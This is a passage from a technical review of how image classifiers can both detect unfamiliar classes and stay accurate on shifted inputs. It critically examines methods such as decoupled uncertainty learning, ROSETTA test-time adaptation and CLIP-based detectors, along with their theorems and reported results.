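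The labelled shifted images are then added to the classifier's training data, and the labelled new-class images help train a separate detector. The next table compares the results with SCONE's on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise and textures.

| Labels | Images selected | OOD accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SCONE) | – | 85.56% | 37.15% |
| 100 | Highest scores | 86.62% | 22.16% |
| 100 | Near the edge of the ID data | 85.12% | 41.72% |
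| 500 | Highest scores | 89.96% | 7.50% |
| 1,000 | At random | 89.22% | 9.45% |
| 1,000 | Highest scores | 90.31% | 4.91% |
| 2,000 | Highest scores | 91.09% | 3.60% |

A thousand labels greatly improved both abilities, and the first 500 gave most of the benefit. Choosing images by gradient score helped, but even a thousand labels on random images gave far better results than SCONE. Selection matters more when labels are scarce. The hundred images with the highest scores included 43 from new classes, while the hundred near the edge of the ID data included only 6, too few to train a good detector.

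Bai, Du and colleagues also give a bound on the classifier's error on shifted inputs. The informal version in their main text adds twice the largest possible loss to the other terms. No classifier's average loss can exceed the largest possible loss, so this version holds for every classifier and gives no information about the method. The bound also doesn't cover detection.

The human labels may not account for the whole improvement over SCONE. SCONE computes its energy score from the class logits, whereas the method with human labels trains a separate function to recognise new classes. The experiments don't test how much of the improvement comes from the separate function.

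## Can a model signal unfamiliarity without becoming less sure of its answer?

A low class probability is an unreliable sign that an input is new. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet and found that, at the usual threshold, maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted as familiar an average of 66.5% of images from three new-class sets. Outlier training improves detection but can make a network less confident, and more often wrong, about shifted inputs. A model could avoid this by using two separate signals, one for which class is most likely and one for how far the input lies from what the model has learned. It could then label a deer "car" with 90% probability and still flag the image as unfamiliar, while giving a car in snow a confident label and no flag.

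### Two predictions with the same probabilities

A Dirichlet distribution can carry both signals. An ordinary classifier outputs a single list of class probabilities, such as 90% car, 5% truck and 5% bus. A Dirichlet is a distribution over such lists, so it also describes how much the plausible lists differ from one another. It has one positive parameter per class, α₁ … α_K, and its density at the list μ₁ … μ_K is proportional to

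μ₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × μ_K^(α_K − 1)

The parameters sum to α₀, the strength of the distribution. The model's prediction is the average list, which gives class k the probability α_k / α₀.

The parameters (18, 1, 1) and (1.8, 0.1, 0.1) both give "car" a probability of 90%. The first set has a strength of 20, which we can read as a lot of evidence, and virtually every plausible list of class probabilities gives "car" the highest probability. The second has a strength of 2. Most of its plausible lists give "car" a probability close to 1, but about one in twenty gives it less than half.

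The overall uncertainty of a prediction is the entropy of its average list. Data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual lists, which is the doubt that would remain if we knew which list was right. Distributional uncertainty is doubt about which list is right. One way to measure it is to subtract data uncertainty from overall uncertainty. The table gives rounded values for all three in nats.

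| Parameters | Probability of "car" | Strength | Overall uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Distributional uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (18, 1, 1) | 0.90 | 20 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| (1.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.90 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |

From the first row to the second, distributional uncertainty rises more than fourfold while the class probabilities stay the same. Those probabilities fix the total uncertainty, which is the sum of distributional and data uncertainty, so data uncertainty must fall by the same amount.

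The energy score is already a signal of this kind. If a network sets each parameter to the exponential of a logit, the average list is the ordinary softmax prediction, and the energy is minus the logarithm of the strength. The first two rows then have energies of −3.0 and −0.7. Subtracting the same amount from every logit moves the network from the first row to the second without changing the MSP.

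### Decoupled uncertainty learning

In 2018, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales introduced prior networks, which output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. They trained the network to output a flat Dirichlet for outliers, such as one with parameters (1, 1, 1) when there are three classes. This raises distributional uncertainty, which signals that an input is unfamiliar, but it also makes the expected class probabilities equal, so the training lowers the network's confidence in the class too.

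Zhang and colleagues designed decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL) to raise only the distributional uncertainty. They start with a classifier that has already learned the known classes, and note the class probabilities p₀ and the distributional uncertainty h₀ that it gives to each auxiliary outlier. They then fine-tune it to minimise

(average classification loss on ID data) + λ × (average of max(0, h₀ + m − h) on outliers) + γ × (average of KL(p ‖ p₀) on outliers)

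where p and h are the current values for the same outlier.

- The classification loss keeps the network accurate on the known classes.
- The detection term penalises an outlier until its distributional uncertainty has risen by the margin m. (In one experiment Zhang and colleagues squared this term and used a fixed target instead.)
- The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the class probabilities are the same as before fine-tuning and grows as they move away.

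Suppose an outlier starts at (18, 1, 1). Moving it to (1.8, 0.1, 0.1) leaves the last term at zero, while flattening it to (1, 1, 1) raises the term to 0.93 nats. Zhang and colleagues first wrote this term as a requirement that the prediction's entropy stay constant, then replaced it with the divergence because the constrained problem was hard to optimise. The divergence is also stricter, because it heavily penalises a prediction that switches from 90% car to 90% truck, even though the entropy stays the same.

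The deployed system takes its label from the class probabilities and flags an input if the distributional uncertainty is above a threshold. The last term of the fine-tuning loss holds predictions steady only on outliers, so it protects shifted inputs, such as cars in snow, indirectly. If fine-tuning changes a network's behaviour in similar ways on both kinds of input, holding predictions steady on outliers should also do so on shifted inputs.

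### Results on noisy images

The next table compares DUL with ordinary training, using the same Gaussian noise as Zhang and colleagues' other main tests. The last column shows the competing method with the lowest FPR95. POEM searches for the most informative outliers to train on. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs on CIFAR and three on ImageNet-200. They come from the paper's appendix, since its main table gives variances for CIFAR.

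| Known classes, outliers | OOD accuracy, no outliers | OOD accuracy, DUL | FPR95, DUL | Best rival: FPR95, OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | 87.35 ± 0.58% | 88.01 ± 0.54% | 5.89 ± 0.35% | POEM: 3.32%, 78.89% |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 87.35 ± 0.58% | 87.93 ± 0.62% | 6.87 ± 0.82% | WOODS: 7.58%, 83.12% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 55.95 ± 1.38% | 56.27 ± 1.82% | 12.49 ± 0.22% | POEM: 9.89%, 42.18% |
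| CIFAR-100, TIN-597 | 55.95 ± 1.38% | 56.19 ± 1.53% | 23.32 ± 1.11% | Prior network: 25.02%, 47.67% |
| ImageNet-200, other 800 classes | 74.84 ± 0.47% | 75.59 ± 0.12% | 49.14 ± 0.13% | Max-Logit: 51.62%, 74.84% |

DUL kept OOD accuracy at the level of ordinary training in all five settings, and ID accuracy changed by no more than half a point. On CIFAR it also detected new classes far better than any detector that used no outliers. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, DUL had about the same FPR95 as the entropy penalty but avoided the loss of accuracy that the penalty caused.

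Zhang and colleagues call the result "dual-optimal", which is too strong. The gains in OOD accuracy are about the size of the variation between runs, so they are evidence that DUL does no harm to generalisation but not that it improves it, as we would expect from a method that keeps predictions where they were. POEM, the energy penalty and the prior network all had a lower FPR95 than DUL on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC. The prior network, the closest competitor there, had an FPR95 1.6 points lower than DUL's and an OOD accuracy 2.5 points lower, so an engineer who cared mostly about detection might prefer it.

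DUL's advantage nearly disappears on ImageNet-200, where Max-Logit came within 2.5 points of its FPR95 without using outliers or fine-tuning. DUL still accepted almost half of the new-class images. In one run, its FPR95 ranged from 30.76% on textures to 72.40% on SSB-hard, whose classes come from the larger ImageNet collection.

The appendix tests fifteen corruptions rather than just one kind of noise. DUL's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.29% with ImageNet-RC and 75.92% with TIN-597, compared with 76.36% for ordinary training. Even on glass blur, where the entropy penalty had done the most harm, DUL scored 57.23%, within half a percentage point of ordinary training. But the corruptions are all artificial, so these results don't show that DUL also protects accuracy on sketches, paintings or photographs from another collection.

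DUL still needs auxiliary outliers, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and how well it detects unfamiliar images depends on which outliers it is trained with. After training on CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC, it accepted none of the scene photographs that had been shrunk to CIFAR's size, but 44.65% of those from the same source that had been cropped to that size. The ImageNet-RC images are also shrunken, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise the traces of shrinking. A small crop may also be harder to recognise as new if it shows less of the scene. With TIN-597 as the outliers, DUL accepted 3.80% of the shrunken photographs and 7.05% of the cropped ones. Two of the six test sets consist of shrunken scenes, and DUL's FPR95 on both was zero with ImageNet-RC, which makes its average look better than its overall performance on the other four.

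### Which part does the work?

Zhang and colleagues also added DUL's last term to the two older penalties, on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC.

| Training | OOD accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty | 79.03% | 96.10% | 3.61% |
| Energy penalty with DUL's last term | 87.45% | 95.19% | 6.17% |
| Entropy penalty | 72.57% | 96.04% | 6.63% |
| Entropy penalty with DUL's last term | 87.41% | 96.10% | 29.56% |
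| DUL | 88.01% | 96.02% | 5.89% |

The energy penalty with the extra term performed almost as well as DUL, except that it lost nearly a point of ID accuracy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from holding the class probabilities steady while another quantity changes, whether that quantity is the energy or comes from the Dirichlet.

The entropy penalty can act only on the class probabilities. It is meant to flatten them on outliers, while the last term is meant to keep them unchanged, and the detector uses those same probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' results, accuracy rose by almost 15 points with this combination, although they write that it could not substantially improve accuracy. Detection got worse, with FPR95 rising from 6.63% to 29.56%.

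The sensitive-robust theorem would lead us to expect this failure, and DUL's success does not contradict the theorem. The theorem restricts a classifier only when its class probabilities on new-class inputs are close to uniform, and DUL does not change those probabilities. If every deer keeps a prediction of 90% car, 5% truck and 5% bus, the theorem's lower limit on cross-entropy falls below zero, however similar deer and shifted cars may be. Zhang and colleagues explain in their conference slides that high distributional uncertainty does not ensure high overall uncertainty, so the reasoning behind the dilemma no longer holds.

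DUL's predictions on outliers remain confident, so its detection loss, as the theorem defines it, is not small. By that measure DUL is a poor detector, but it detects outliers with a score that the theorem doesn't cover.

### What does distributional uncertainty measure?

The training gives little reason to believe that the score measures missing evidence, despite its name. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) examine evidential deep learning, a family of methods that also train a single network to output a Dirichlet distribution. They conclude that when these methods work well on practical tasks, they do so despite estimating uncertainty poorly. Modelling uncertainty about the network's weights can help, but it requires more computation.

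*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) summarises proofs that the usual evidential losses are lowest when the Dirichlet concentrates on a single list of probabilities. In the squared-error version, this is because the expected loss is the squared error of the average list plus the variance of the plausible lists around it. For an average of 90%, 5% and 5%, that variance is 0.185 / (α₀ + 1), so the network can always lower its loss by raising the strength α₀, however many similar images it was trained on.

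In practice, an added penalty and early stopping prevent full collapse, so the strength depends partly on the engineer's settings. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, gives this penalty a final weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* cites the view that the approach is a useful heuristic, not an exact measurement.

These proofs don't apply directly to DUL because its loss is different. Its classification loss on known images depends on the class probabilities, and its detection term rewards a high score on outliers. The score is therefore best understood as a learned measure of resemblance to the auxiliary outliers. This is enough for a detector, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag inputs that resemble neither the outliers nor the known classes.

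The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. On CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues use the differential entropy of the Dirichlet's density, which is highest when the density is spread evenly over all possible lists of class probabilities. It is −4.0 for (18, 1, 1) and −15.0 for (1.8, 0.1, 0.1), so the prediction with less evidence counts as more certain. This happens because parameters below 1 concentrate the density at the edges, and any such concentration lowers differential entropy. A Dirichlet with average probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% cannot score much above −4.0, while the flat one scores −0.7. To raise the measure further, a network has to even out its class probabilities, which DUL's last term penalises.

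The reported averages suggest that the CIFAR networks avoid this conflict by departing from the theory. On clean CIFAR-10 images, DUL's predictions averaged an entropy of 0.03 nats and a differential entropy of −21.23. A ten-class Dirichlet with such confident probabilities can't have a differential entropy above about −60, so the two figures can't describe the same Dirichlet. The network probably uses different formulas to derive its class probabilities and its Dirichlet parameters from the logits. Both signals are still usable, but they are not the data and distributional parts of a single prediction's uncertainty.

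For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead measured distributional uncertainty by the strength, which ranks the two examples correctly. However, their version keeps every parameter at 1 or above, as *probly* also does. With three classes, a 90% prediction then needs a strength of at least 20, which rules out (1.8, 0.1, 0.1). With 200 classes, it needs at least 1,990. Any input with a lower strength must have a top class probability below 90%, so the two signals remain partly dependent on each other.

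### A confident label on a flagged image

DUL helps the classifier keep the right label for a noisy image, but the detector can still flag the image as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 images and averaged both kinds of uncertainty, using ImageNet-RC as the outliers.

| Variance of the noise | Overall uncertainty, without DUL | Overall uncertainty, with DUL | Differential entropy, without DUL | Differential entropy, with DUL |
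|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −21.33 | −21.23 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.48 | −15.62 | −16.96 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 1.14 | −12.85 | −14.58 |

Without DUL, predictions under the heaviest noise were almost uniform, with entropy close to the ten-class maximum of 2.30 nats. DUL halved the overall uncertainty. But with DUL, differential entropy still rose by more than 6, towards its maximum of −12.80, so the detector scored noisy images of known classes as much less familiar than clean ones.

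Zhang and colleagues present this combination of low overall and high distributional uncertainty as the intended result. Under the full-spectrum standard, the flags on noisy images would be false alarms. Because of these flags, a user might receive few of the correct labels that DUL preserves on such images. The paper's FPR95 figures don't include these errors, because the threshold and the test use only clean images as the known inputs. The detector's average scores on noisy images were at least somewhat lower with DUL than without it, so DUL may lead to fewer false alarms, but the averages don't show how many images cross the threshold.

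The published evidence for DUL seems to come only from its inventors, so a replication that counted these false alarms would be especially useful. It could also resolve some inconsistencies in the paper. For example, an appendix table of the combined corruption results lists CIFAR-100 error rates under the CIFAR-10 heading.

### A separate output for detection

We can separate the signals more simply by adding an extra output for detection. If we freeze the classifier and train a small detection head on its features, or a second network on the images themselves, no class prediction can change, so OOD accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images would remain exactly 87.35%. Zhang and colleagues argue that detectors with an extra output require training the classifier again from scratch, whereas DUL can fine-tune any finished one. Their objection applies to designs that train both outputs together, but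 not to those that freeze the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues' results don't include this comparison, which is the one most needed to evaluate DUL. A head on frozen features can't recover information that the classifier has discarded, so its detection might be worse than DUL's. A second network wouldn't have that restriction, but running it would take more computation. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* also separates detection from another task, in this case transfer, by using different layers for each.

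Post-hoc detectors that alter a network's activations could also change its predicted label. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared several such detectors on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and found that accuracy stayed stable on average.

The evidence on accuracy is less complete when the outputs share a network and are trained together. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) compared Outlier Exposure with a classifier that has an extra class for outliers. On CIFAR-100 the two had almost the same accuracy, at 77.13% and 77.30%, but these figures are for ordinary images and don't show how accurate either method is on shifted ones.

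Their detection results also show a disadvantage of separating the signals completely. Scoring images by the probability of the extra class alone gave an average AUROC of 88.48%, but only 60.96% on CIFAR-10 images, which resemble those of CIFAR-100. A score that also used the network's confidence in the known classes reached 90.23% on average and 75.34% on CIFAR-10 images, about the same as Outlier Exposure. Uncertainty about the class seems to help detect new classes similar to the known ones, and a detector that ignores the class probabilities loses that evidence.

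Bai, Du and colleagues' method with human labels also uses a separate detector, and it improved both OOD accuracy and detection. But its classifier was trained on labelled noisy images, which would raise accuracy even without the detector.

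## Does the conflict persist in vision-language models and in models that adapt after deployment?

A classifier can keep learning during use through test-time adaptation. If its camera moves from sunshine into snow, for example, it can adjust to the snowy images without any labels. Researchers first developed this method for image streams that contain only known classes. A real road may also have deer on it, which the classifier wasn't trained to recognise, and an adjustment that helps it recognise cars in snow can also make it mistake the deer for a known class.

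### Learning to be more confident

TENT, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapts a network by minimising the entropy of its predictions. For each incoming batch, it changes the normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the features, to make the predictions more confident.

Suppose a network has two classes, and let g again be the "car" logit minus the "truck" logit. A batch contains three cars in snow, whose g values are 2, 1 and −0.5, and a deer, whose g is 1. The network mislabels the third car as a truck. Suppose adaptation can change only one number, b, which the network adds to every g.

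A prediction becomes more confident as g moves away from zero. Raising b does this for three of the four images, so entropy minimisation raises it. At b = 1 the cars are at 3, 2 and 0.5, all with the right label, and the average entropy has fallen from 0.55 to 0.40 nats. But the network's confidence that the deer is a car has risen from 73% to 88%. (If b kept rising, trucks would turn into "cars" as well, so several methods add a term that rewards a spread of classes across the batch.)

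One possible remedy is to raise the entropy of predictions for images that a detector judges to be new. A detector that uses the logits must flag both the second car and the deer or neither, because g is 1 for both. If it flags both, and the network raises their entropy while lowering that of the other two cars, b settles at about −1.07. Both flagged images are then at −0.07, so the deer's prediction is almost even, as intended, but the second car is now labelled "truck". Only one of the three cars has the right label, compared with two before any adaptation.

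Several methods try to adapt a model when the test data include new classes. OSTTA (Jungsoo Lee and colleagues, 2023) filters out images that seem likely to mislead the update. UniEnt (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) splits each batch by energy score, then lowers entropy on the images it treats as belonging to known classes and raises it on the rest. AEO (Dong, Chatzi and Fink, 2025) makes a similar split using a fixed entropy threshold.

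Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how often such splits are wrong. They used heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the known inputs and equally corrupted house numbers as the new ones. Even with the best threshold, which can't be found without labels, entropy correctly separated only 75.98% of the images, and only 67.08% on corrupted ImageNet. A network that adapts to such a split therefore adapts in the wrong direction on many images.

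### Turning features instead of stretching them

Zhao and colleagues propose ROSETTA, a method that does not raise entropy at all. They start from the fact that a class's logit is the length of the class's weight vector times the length of the image's feature vector times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The weight vectors stay fixed during adaptation, so a network can gain confidence either by turning the features towards the class or by lengthening them. With a weight vector of length 1, features of length 5 and a cosine of 0.6, the logit is 3. Doubling the length of the features raises it to 6, although they point no more towards the class than before. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, entropy minimisation lengthened the features of all inputs, including the house numbers.

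ROSETTA keeps entropy minimisation for images that it judges to be known and adds two losses:

- The angular loss is one minus the cosine between an image's features and a running average for its class, so it rewards turning rather than stretching.
- The norm loss is the sum of the absolute feature values of images that it judges to be new, so it shrinks their features and lowers their logits.

ROSETTA still needs a detector to split the batch, and that detector still makes mistakes, but they may do less harm. If the norm loss shortens a misjudged car's feature vector without changing its direction, the order of the logits stays the same and so does the predicted label.

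The tests used fifteen corruptions at the highest severity. In the CIFAR tests, half of each batch came from known classes and half from new ones. The known-class images were all corrupted, so false alarms on shifted inputs counted against the detector, unlike in the main tests of SCONE and decoupled uncertainty learning.

| Adaptation | CIFAR-10: OOD accuracy | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | ImageNet: OOD accuracy | ImageNet: FPR95 |
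|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.73% | 79.45% | 28.21% | 94.74% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 84.20% | 76.84% | 43.57% | 93.39% |
| TENT | 79.38% | 95.94% | 45.82% | 96.47% |
| TENT with UniEnt | 84.31% | 36.74% | 47.53% | 95.21% |
| TENT with ROSETTA | 84.34% | 29.91% | 48.01% | 95.08% |

On CIFAR-10, TENT made the network worse at both tasks. Adding house numbers to the stream lowered its accuracy by more than 6 points, from 85.85%. The second row shows a simpler adaptation, which only recalculates the averages and variances in the normalisation layers from the incoming images. It improved both abilities on both datasets, so adapting to a shift need not weaken detection. On ImageNet, none of the methods detected new classes much better than chance, and detection barely changed even when accuracy rose by up to 20 points.

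Zhao and colleagues argue that lowering and raising entropy together inevitably causes a trade-off. But UniEnt, which uses this approach, beat TENT on both measures in the table. The trade-off is clearer when UniEnt is added to EATA, a more selective version of entropy minimisation. On CIFAR-100, UniEnt raised EATA's AUROC from 88.64% to 93.42% but lowered its accuracy from 60.63% to 59.75%.

The conflict also persists in ROSETTA, though it is smaller. In four comparisons on CIFAR, adding the norm loss to the rest of the method raised AUROC by 6 to 10 points but lowered OOD accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points. With TENT on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 85.63% to 93.75% and accuracy fell from 85.66% to 84.34%. This is a much better trade-off than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with auxiliary outliers, where the entropy penalty lowered accuracy by 15 points, but the two studies used different networks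 and corruptions.

The claim that ROSETTA is consistently best on both measures is too strong. When Zhao and colleagues combined it with OSTTA on CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than a variant called UniEnt+ (85.56% against 84.30%) but had a worse FPR95 (18.96% against 11.56%). Its advantage also depends on how common new images are. On a combined measure of classification and detection, it scored slightly higher than UniEnt+ when known and new images were equally common, and slightly lower when there were five known images for each new one. Most cameras record new things far less often than one image in six. With no new images at all, ROSETTA was 1.8 points less accurate than TENT on CIFAR-10 but 1.1 points more accurate on ImageNet.

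The premise that images of new classes have shorter features also failed at the start of adaptation, when corrupted images of known classes had shorter features than corrupted images of new classes. Zhao and colleagues reported this result but left the reason to further study. A detector based on feature length would be least reliable just after the weather changes, when the network has had little time to adapt.

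Other experiments tested a shift other than corruption, using videos of the same actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Adding ROSETTA to AEO lowered FPR95 by 2 to 11 points in all four of these experiments and never reduced accuracy. In one of the four, however, the network that did not adapt at all was the most accurate.

### Classifying by name

CLIP maps images and captions into one shared space and doesn't need a fixed list of classes. Engineers build a classifier by encoding a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a car". The classifier predicts the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Detectors can use the same similarities. For example, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) computes an MSP from them.

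Fine-tuning uses labelled examples to adjust the encoders or the captions, and it can change accuracy and detection separately. Here are invented similarities for two images before and after fine-tuning on vehicles in sunshine.

| Image | Stage | "Car" | "Truck" | "Bus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in snow | Before | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Deer | Before | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Car in snow | After | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
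| Deer | After | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Before fine-tuning, the model mislabels the car, but a detector could easily separate the two images by their highest similarities, 0.28 and 0.20. Afterwards the label is right, but the highest similarities are 0.34 and 0.33, so the images are much harder to separate. Detection compares similarities between images, so it can get worse even when the order of similarities within each image, which determines accuracy, improves. The training examples included no deer, so nothing in the fine-tuning controlled how similar the deer image became to the captions. Its similarity to all three could just as well have fallen, and then both accuracy and detection would have improved.

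A fine-tuning study therefore has to measure both detection and accuracy on shifted images. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) compares MCM, which needs no training, with LoCoOp, which learns the wording of the captions from examples. LoCoOp had the lower FPR95 on every test. It scored 24.80% and MCM 31.10% on CLEAR100, a set of photographs from successive periods, with COCO images as the new classes. But the comparison covers only detection, so it can't show whether learning the captions changed accuracy on shifted images.

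### A frozen model with captions

Naiknaware and Sekeh's own method, T-QPM, keeps both of CLIP's encoders frozen. It assumes that every test image comes with a caption, and it combines four scores:

1. how well the image matches the names of the known classes
2. how closely its class probabilities resemble those of known images from the current period
3. how well the caption matches the class names
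4. how closely the caption's class probabilities resemble those of known images from the current period

The detector adds the two image scores and subtracts the two caption scores. Training sets only the weights of the second and fourth scores. It penalises differences between the detector's scores for an image and for a corrupted copy, which should reduce false alarms on shifted inputs. Subtracting the caption scores is meant to catch images that look different from a known class although their captions mention it. But the subtraction also makes the detector more likely to flag an ordinary photograph of a car captioned "a car in the snow".

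Freezing the encoders should remove any conflict in the labels. In the published formulas, neither trained weight affects the class predictions, so training can't improve or worsen classification. Any remaining conflict could only affect the flags, as with a post-hoc detector.

The reported accuracies don't fit this account. Naiknaware and Sekeh compare T-QPM with DPM, an earlier detector for CLIP that uses only the two image scores. In the last of the ten periods of CLEAR100, T-QPM labelled 96.20% of blurred images correctly and DPM 92.42%. On JPEG-compressed images, the figures were 99.15% and 93.20%. Something other than the two trained weights must explain these gaps. T-QPM was also more accurate on compressed images than on the originals in seven of the ten periods, which is odd because compression removes information. On blurred images from CLEAR10, a smaller set, DPM was more accurate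 in all ten periods, by 0.6 points on average. Naiknaware and Sekeh nevertheless state that T-QPM consistently outperforms DPM.

T-QPM's reported detection results are much better than DPM's. With COCO as the new classes, T-QPM's FPR95 on CLEAR100 rose from 13.64% in the first period to 20.50% in the last, while DPM's rose from 41.46% to 47.66%. But the tables contain regularities that separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce. Naiknaware and Sekeh ran the tests on two versions of CLIP, which divide images into patches of different sizes. All thirty FPR95 figures for MCM and all thirty for LoCoOp are exactly 2.00 points higher on the second version than on the first. On Core50, a third set of known images, DPM's figures on the second version are 1.15 times those on the first in the early period and 1.18 times in the late one, to within rounding. The multipliers for T-QPM are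 1.10 and 1.12. Until someone explains these patterns or repeats the experiments, the results are weak evidence that a frozen CLIP avoids the trade-off.

It is also hard to call any of these images "new" to CLIP, because it learned from a huge collection of captioned web images that almost certainly included most of the everyday objects in COCO and the other test sets. It can probably recognise a deer and match it to the word, for example. For CLIP, a "new" class is one whose name the engineers left off the list, and good results on such classes may not carry over to classes that were absent from its training data. By contrast, the network in Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests had learned only from CIFAR-10, so house numbers were new to it when the stream began. As with ImageNet-R, some of the "new" images may also show known classes, since COCO and similar collections contain many ordinary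 scenes.

### When the world changes gradually

SCONE trains with an energy margin on one fixed mixture of unlabelled deployment data. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a series of mixtures from successive periods and adds a penalty on sudden changes in the network's confidence. Suppose the share of images with a top class probability below 0.8 rises from 10% one month to 18% the next. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, this rise triggers the penalty, and training pushes the network back towards its earlier level of confidence.

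The penalty uses ID images and shifted images but not images of new classes, so someone must first separate the shifted images from those of new classes. SCONE was designed to make this separation unnecessary.

The main tests used CLEAR and Yearbook, a collection of American school portraits that covers about a century, with Gaussian noise added to create the shifted images. On CLEAR, with photographs of places as the new classes, Naiknaware and colleagues report that with a vision transformer, Temp-SCONE was more accurate than SCONE on both clean and noisy images, and one version of it also had the lowest FPR95 in the later periods. With a convolutional network, Temp-SCONE was more accurate on noisy images, but its detection results were mixed. The penalty may therefore ease the conflict in one network design but not in another. Yearbook is a weaker test of detecting new classes because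 its "new" images are also photographs of faces.

Another experiment suggests how much the results vary by chance. Naiknaware and colleagues trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and then on three other datasets in turn. SCONE and Temp-SCONE should perform alike in the first step, because the penalty is zero when there is no earlier period to compare with. With house numbers as the new classes, their FPR95s in that step were 56.08% and 64.88%. If nothing else differed, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 9 points.

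SCONE was also a much weaker baseline here than in Bai and colleagues' original experiments with Gaussian noise and house numbers. Its OOD accuracy was 59.25%, compared with 84.69% in those experiments.

In the second step, with Imagenette as the known data, both methods labelled only about 5% of clean images correctly, while random guessing would get 10%. Naiknaware and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the abrupt change of domain. But Imagenette's ten classes, which include churches and golf balls, differ from CIFAR-10's. The images belong to classes that are new to the original network, rather than showing familiar classes in a new style, so the result doesn't measure OOD generalisation as defined here.

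### A theorem about two moments

*Temp-SCONE* and *T-QPM* share a theorem that extends the sensitive-robust dilemma to two successive times, t and t + 1. In simplified notation, it states that

G(t+1) − G(t) ≥ C + M(t) − M(t+1) − k × (D + S) − F

G is the average cross-entropy on shifted inputs, as in the single-step theorem, so the left side is the growth in error. The other terms are as follows:

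- M is the network's confidence, its highest class probability.
- D adds up the disparity discrepancies between shifted and new-class inputs at the two times.
- S adds up the detection terms at the two times. Each is small when predictions on new-class inputs are close to uniform.
- F depends on the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predicted probabilities.
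- C and k are constants, and k is positive.

The proof subtracts a new upper bound on the error at t from the single-step lower bound on the error at t + 1, so the detection terms add up instead of cancelling.

Naiknaware and colleagues interpret the result as a conflict between the change in detection and the change in generalisation, but S is a sum, not a difference. If a model detects deer badly in January and well in February, January's poor result keeps S large and the lower limit low. The theorem is therefore weakest when detection has just improved, which is the case that matters most to an engineer.

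The confidence terms add less than they seem to. Before they enter the proof, the limit contains the change in the entropy of the true labels. Naiknaware and colleagues then replace this change with M(t) − M(t+1) plus a constant, which they assume is no larger than the change, so the replacement can only lower the limit. The step that introduces the Fisher information is also incomplete, and they call part of it a conjecture.

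The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the methods in the two papers, because it concerns detectors based on the maximum softmax probability, whereas Temp-SCONE uses energy and T-QPM combines several scores. It doesn't show that steadier confidence improves either out-of-distribution generalisation or detection.

### An optimiser that looks ahead

Sekeh and Zhang (2026), in *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer*, try to choose updates that will still help after the environment has changed. They borrow the idea of a value function from reinforcement learning. It takes a summary of the detector's current state, such as the average energies of known and suspected new images, and predicts how well the detector will perform in future. Each update then has two parts:

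new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the current loss) + η′ × (gradient of the predicted value)

The first part is ordinary gradient descent. The second moves the weights towards states from which the value function predicts fewer missed new-class inputs. Their step sizes are η and η′.

Sekeh and Zhang analyse the method by splitting any change in error into a part due to the environment and a part due to the update. Suppose the error on shifted inputs rises from 0.50 to 0.62 between summer and winter, and the old weights would have had an error of 0.66 in winter. The environment then added 0.16, and the update, which is the only part the optimiser can affect, removed 0.04.

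Their main theorem states that, for small steps and slow changes in the environment, the guided optimiser beats gradient descent on both generalisation and detection. Its advantage in generalisation grows linearly with the number of periods, but the error terms grow quadratically, so the guarantee is strongest early on.

This apparent proof that the conflict can be avoided already assumes that conclusion. One of its assumptions, which Sekeh and Zhang call "gradient conflict", requires the gradient of the loss on shifted inputs and the gradient of the energy on new-class inputs to point in broadly opposite directions. A step that raises the energy of deer, as a detector needs, then lowers the loss on cars in snow, so the two goals agree despite the assumption's name.

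They offer a simple case in which training changes only the final layer, and give a condition under which the assumption is supposed to hold. By their own formula, the condition implies the reverse. For a shifted image with class probabilities p and a new-class image with probabilities p′, the product of the two gradients is

(y − p) · p′ × (similarity of the two images' features)

where y has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The assumption needs this to be negative on average, but the stated condition makes it positive.

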